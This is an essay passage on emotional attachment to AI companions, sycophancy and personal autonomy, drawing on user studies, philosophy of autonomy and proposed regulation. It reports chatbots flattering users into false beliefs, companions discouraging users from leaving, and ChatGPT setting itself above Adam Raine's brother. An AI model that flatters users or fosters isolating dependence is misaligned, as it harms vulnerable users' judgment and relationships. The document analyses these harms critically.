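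Participants did not need to be attached for this to happen, but attached users may encounter more sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues found that making a model more relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that she turned to her companion because he would say she was right and her boyfriend was wrong.

Agreement can also lead to deference. Another participant told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. He replied that backing away was a smart way to protect herself. She said she came to trust him more as a result and asked for his judgment more often. Her deference followed this validation, so the affection between them may have contributed little.

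Sharma and colleagues found much the same pattern on a larger scale. When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it did so far more often by confirming what the user already believed than by making something up, and users then built on that confirmation. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true even when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know they had been misled. Users who regretted something they had done gave lower ratings.

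Claude's own behavior could also explain the association between attachment and harm in the Claude data. Claude may have agreed more with attached users, perhaps because they more often asked it to take their side. Those users would then have ended up with worse beliefs even if they were no more deferential than anyone else.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies used random assignment to create lasting bonds and then tested whether those bonds made people worse at resisting bad advice. Kirk and colleagues came closest, by randomly giving some people a relationship-seeking chatbot and others a cold one. A stronger experiment could do the same but run for several months. Both chatbots would need to be equally sycophantic, so that extra agreement from one of them could not explain the result.

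Near the end, participants would answer low-stakes questions with known answers, perhaps for a small cash prize. They would give an answer, get the chatbot's advice, which would sometimes be wrong, and then answer again. If the bond causes deference, people with the relationship-seeking chatbot should switch from a correct answer to a wrong one more often. Recording the first answer would also separate deference from agreement, since a person who starts out wrong and only grows more confident has not deferred. Some participants in each group could get the same advice from an unfamiliar chatbot, which would show whether the bond increases trust in their own chatbot or in chatbots generally.

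Such a trial might produce only mild attachment, and researchers could not ethically make lonely people dependent to study them. They could instead recruit people who already have companions and randomly deliver the same bad advice through either the companion or a plain assistant. This would show whether users are worse at spotting mistakes made by a chatbot they love. It would not prove that attachment was responsible, since users may also trust a companion because it has been right before.

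## When attachment compromises autonomy, and when it does not

Suppose that Tom has quarrelled with his sister for years. Every night for months he talks it over with an AI companion he loves, and then he writes to his sister that he wants no further contact. Even if the bond swayed him, an effect no experiment has yet shown, he has not necessarily lost any autonomy. People make such decisions after long talks with a wife or an old friend, and few would say the decision was not theirs. Sharma and colleagues also do not count deferring to a chatbot as disempowering in itself.

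Philosophers have long argued about people who willingly let someone else run their lives. Their conclusions about Tom would depend on which facts about him they think matter.

### Approving of one's own dependence

Harry Frankfurt's influential theory starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. For Frankfurt, people govern themselves when they act on the desire they want to act on and endorse it wholeheartedly. By this standard, an addict who hates his craving but gives in to it does not govern himself.

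Tom would fail it too if he kept deleting the app in shame and reinstalling it the next day. But if he has thought about how much he relies on his companion and is glad of it, the reliance is his own, however strong. Distress at losing the companion doesn't by itself show that his autonomy is compromised, since many people would be just as distressed at losing a husband.

*Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) lays out Gerald Dworkin's two conditions for autonomy. People must identify with their desires and values after critical reflection, and nothing may influence that reflection in a way that makes its result alien to them. Dworkin called the second condition procedural independence. It restricts how someone comes to approve of their life, but not what kind of life it is, so Dworkin accepted that a person could autonomously choose to live at another's command.

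Tom may lack procedural independence if he reflected on the bond in the chat. Perhaps he asked his companion whether he relied on it too much, and it told him their relationship was healthy. His approval of the bond would then be partly a product of the bond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the general problem that manipulation can taint people's judgments about their desires as easily as the desires themselves, and that the same problem arises again at any higher level of judgment.

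John Christman, who wrote that entry, responds by looking at the person's history. He would ask how Tom came to want the break, and whether Tom would accept that process if he could examine it free of the same influence. If Tom read the old transcripts, he might find that his companion took his side on the first night and never asked what his sister might have meant. If that dismayed him, the decision was less his own than he thought. If he found instead that the companion had often questioned his part in the quarrel, he might stand by his decision.

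This verdict would apply only to Tom's decision to cut off his sister. A person can be autonomous in general but not with respect to a particular habit or choice, so Tom could still be autonomous in loving his companion.

Users may find this test hard to apply to themselves. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the sycophantic model more than the critical one, so someone who was flattered for months may remember it as good advice. The test also faces a difficulty in principle. Garnett points out in *Ghost-Written Lives* that people can acquire deferential values through the same upbringing and education that give them all their other values, so their history need not show which values are deferential. Tom's friends, like the companion, may have taken his side for years without hearing from his sister, and if the companion's loyalty distorted his thinking, perhaps theirs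 did too.

### Answering for a decision

Garnett's main example is the Deferential Wife, whom the philosopher Thomas Hill invented in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She seldom forms values of her own, and she is proud to serve him. If her deference is wholehearted, Frankfurt has no grounds for denying that she is autonomous. Hill's own objection was moral. In *Servility and self-respect*, Hill (1991) treats servility as a vice because it conflicts with a kind of self-respect that people owe themselves, even when they sacrifice nobody's interests but their own.

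In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund (2011) argues that a person can be highly deferential and still autonomous. A wife committed to deferring to her husband may still hold herself answerable for that commitment, meaning she feels she owes a response when someone fairly asks her to justify it. Her justification doesn't have to succeed, but she must be open to discovering that it fails. Her deference undermines her autonomy only when it is so deep that she hears every challenge as meant for someone else and sees herself as just the messenger.

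Say a cousin asks Tom why he has stopped speaking to his sister. Tom might explain what she did, listen when the cousin remembers it differently, and go home troubled. Westlund would consider him autonomous in this case, even if all his reasons first came from his companion. Tom might instead reply that his companion understands the situation better than anyone and that the cousin should ask it. He then doesn't see the question as one he has to answer, however well he can argue.

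A companion that always agrees can make its user overconfident. Westlund thinks too much confidence can also undermine autonomy, because people who cannot imagine being wrong are not open to challenge. After months of hearing that he is right, Tom may be too sure of himself to listen to his cousin.

Some users have nobody to question their views. Westlund accepts that people can be autonomous even if nobody challenges them, provided they would respond if somebody did. An isolated user with a flattering AI companion could therefore be autonomous and still have a badly one-sided view of his family. Sycophancy can harm a user's judgment without taking away his autonomy.

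*Answerability*, a chapter that defends a rival theory, objects that readiness to answer may be enough to make people morally responsible for their choices without making them autonomous. But Westlund's account has a practical advantage, which *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription* (2022) develops for cases where a person feels autonomous and outsiders disagree. Tom's sister may be certain that a chatbot has brainwashed him, while he is equally certain that it hasn't. If autonomy depends on how he responds to challenges, they can learn something about whether he is autonomous by talking to each other.

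Garnett instead asks whose will a person obeys. He defines practical deference as treating someone's wishes as weighty reasons to act, whatever those wishes are. Following a doctor's advice is different. If you learned that she secretly wished you harm, you would take the medicine she judged best for you, not the one she wanted you to take. Love is different too, because it means serving someone's interests, which sometimes requires refusing what they want. Garnett concludes that the Deferential Wife may have autonomously chosen a life that contains less autonomy.

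Much then depends on what Tom's companion told him. If it said his sister was harming him and he believed it, he was relying on its judgment, not obeying it. That may have been unwise, since it had heard only his side. Suppose instead that the companion said his visits to her made it feel unwanted, and he stopped going for that reason. With a human partner, this could be an act of love, but if a chatbot has no interests, Tom only obeyed a wish that its training led it to express.

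Some users do feel such obligations. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of Replika users who felt compelled to attend to their companion's needs. One wrote on Reddit that they had been "negligent" in creating a companion whose existence depended on their conversations.

### Giving a friend the benefit of the doubt

Perhaps every close bond distorts judgment a little. *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* (2013) explains that Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller have each argued that being a good friend can conflict with believing what the evidence supports. In an example of Stroud's, you hear that your friend Sam slept with someone and then cruelly ignored that person's calls. A good friend looks for a kinder explanation than she would for a stranger. *The Epistemology and Ethics of Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (Warman, 2019) describes how people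 look for evidence that favours their friends, avoid evidence that doesn't, and demand more proof before thinking ill of them. Warman thinks friends should show a limited amount of this bias.

Because the bias concerns the friend, it would affect Tom's decision about his sister indirectly. If he assumes that his companion is wise and means well, he will be slower to notice that it flatters him and quicker to accept what it says about her. He may once have given his sister the same benefit of the doubt.

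Critics of Stroud and Keller reply that good friends need not be irrational. Knowing Sam well gives you evidence about what Sam would do, and you have practical reasons not to condemn a friend on a rumour. These justifications don't carry over well to a chatbot. Months of conversation may show Tom that his companion is patient, but they give him little evidence that it can judge a woman it knows only from his complaints. An update could also change the companion overnight, so its past behaviour is a weaker guide than Sam's. Tom also has less practical reason to avoid suspecting it unfairly, because it probably cannot be hurt as Sam can.

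Users therefore have less excuse for giving a chatbot the benefit of the doubt than friends have for giving it to each other. It is unclear how many users do this. The woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study who told her companion that she wasn't naive clearly did so only up to a point.

### Relationships that make people more independent

Many feminist philosophers reject the idea that the most autonomous person is the one who needs nobody. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar helped establish an alternative called relational autonomy. Philosophers who take this approach see people as socially embedded and study how their relationships and circumstances affect their ability to govern themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes Jennifer Nedelsky's view that relationships with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones, not isolation, make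 people autonomous.

Attachment researchers have a similar idea, the "dependency paradox". Someone whose partner provides a secure base may become more independent, because acting alone feels less risky.

On this view, the important question is how months of talking to his companion have affected Tom's abilities. The companion may have helped him calm down and work out what he thinks, so that he now finds it easier to disagree with others, including the companion. Or he may now be unable to interpret a text from his sister without pasting it into the chat. He could score the same on an attachment questionnaire in both cases. A companion that pleads with its user not to leave is a poor secure base because it discourages independence.

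Some relational theorists go further and define autonomy partly by a person's social conditions. Marina Oshana holds that autonomous people must have real power over the important matters in their lives, so a slave is not autonomous even if contented. Tom can delete the app whenever he likes, which counts towards his autonomy. But if he is too dependent to do so, a company has power over something he cannot do without.

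Critics often charge that theories like Oshana's invite paternalism, and Humphries (2025) defends the theories against this charge in *Defending Relational Autonomy*. In a note for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christman raises the related worry that if people have chosen a subservient life for reasons of faith or moral commitment, denying that they are autonomous implies that they have no authentic voice in the debate about such lives. Telling Tom that loving a chatbot disqualified him from judging his own family would treat him in much the same way.

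### When a company controls the partner

If Tom's wife had urged him to break with his sister, she would have had to live with the result. She would have seen him grieve, and might have had to face his sister again. An AI companion has little or nothing at stake. The company that runs it can also rewrite its personality overnight, as Luka did with Replika in 2023, which no one could do to Tom's wife.

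Knox and colleagues add that a company can shut a companion down, while a companion that stays online has no natural end. It doesn't age or move away, so a user who feels responsible for it may never find a good moment to leave.

Commercial incentives also matter. Knox and colleagues give the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. They distinguish between serving what people want now, as when someone offers a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit, and serving what they want on reflection. Their distinction is close to Frankfurt's. Every night, a companion might give Tom the sympathy he craves, even though on reflection he would rather make peace.

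*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describes how developers can encourage a one-sided bond, for instance by giving a companion a stable personality and a long memory. It warns that lonely people may be easier to manipulate. Adam Raine's family described one such bond to the US Senate, in testimony that Shi and colleagues quote. Adam died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had told him that his brother might love him but had met only the version of Adam he let his brother see, while the chatbot had seen everything and was still his friend.

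A possessive human friend could say the same. People manipulate those who love them, sometimes deliberately and for money. A violent husband can make leaving far more dangerous than any app can. Tom can also reread every word his companion wrote, whereas human influence rarely leaves a full record.

A companion may even help someone escape another person's control. Perhaps Tom's sister has belittled him since childhood, and his family has always told him to put up with it. If the companion was the first to take him seriously, breaking with her could be the most independent thing he has ever done. Knox and colleagues list greater autonomy as a possible benefit of AI companions.

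This is a strong reply, and it means nobody can tell from the break alone whether Tom decided for himself. But the worry about incentives remains. A good friend's advice would depend on how the sister behaves, while a companion trained to keep Tom talking might encourage the break whether she was cruel or kind, since a lonelier Tom would have more reason to come back. One way to check is to give the same companion a version of the story in which the sister is plainly in the right.

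### What disclosure leaves out

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companies that offer companion chatbots to people in the state. According to Shi and colleagues, it requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI when a reasonable person could be misled, and it includes protections for vulnerable users. Disclosure guards against deception, but it would not tell Tom anything new, because he has always known that his companion is an AI.

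Shi and colleagues want the law to cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini beyond any doubt, because people often slide into emotional conversations while using them for something else. They also want rules that address how a person changes over months, and make six proposals:

- At sign-up, platforms would warn users that conversations may come to involve emotional support and may reduce their preference for human connection.
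- During a chat, the system would notify users when it detects a shift from a practical task to emotional support.
- Companies would have to separate emotional support from engagement targets such as time spent or return visits.
- Chatbots would regularly encourage users to share the same concern with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional.
- Regulators would cap what a chatbot can remember from one emotionally supportive conversation to the next.
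- Major platforms would publish independent audits of whether heavy use for emotional support goes along with loneliness or less contact between people.

Attached users would probably lose least from the change to engagement targets. They might lose some flattery and a few guilt-inducing goodbyes, but they would keep the companion. They would lose most from a memory cap, because a companion that forgot a user's divorce would no longer be the one she had confided in, and the loss could feel like a small version of the 2023 Replika update. The cap's benefit is also doubtful, since memory made little difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial.

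Encouraging Tom to talk to other people could give him the challenge that Westlund thinks matters. Such encouragement could also send someone back to a relative who mistreats them, so it would need careful wording. The notices seem more useful to people who have not yet formed a bond than to those who have. A correlation in the audits would not show whether heavy use causes loneliness or loneliness causes heavy use.

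A deeper objection to rules meant to weaken bonds is that respect for autonomy is normally a reason not to interfere with adults for their own good. If Tom has reflected on his attachment and values it, a rule that weakens it against his will overrides the autonomy the rule is supposed to protect.

Some safeguards could help Tom judge better without interfering with the bond. His companion could ask what his sister would say about the quarrel, or ask for his own view before offering one. It could suggest that he wait a week before sending the letter, similar to the small obstacles Gabriel and colleagues recommend. Tom could ignore all of this. He might find such a companion less pleasant to talk to, so a company that depends on engagement has little reason to build it unless users or regulators insist.
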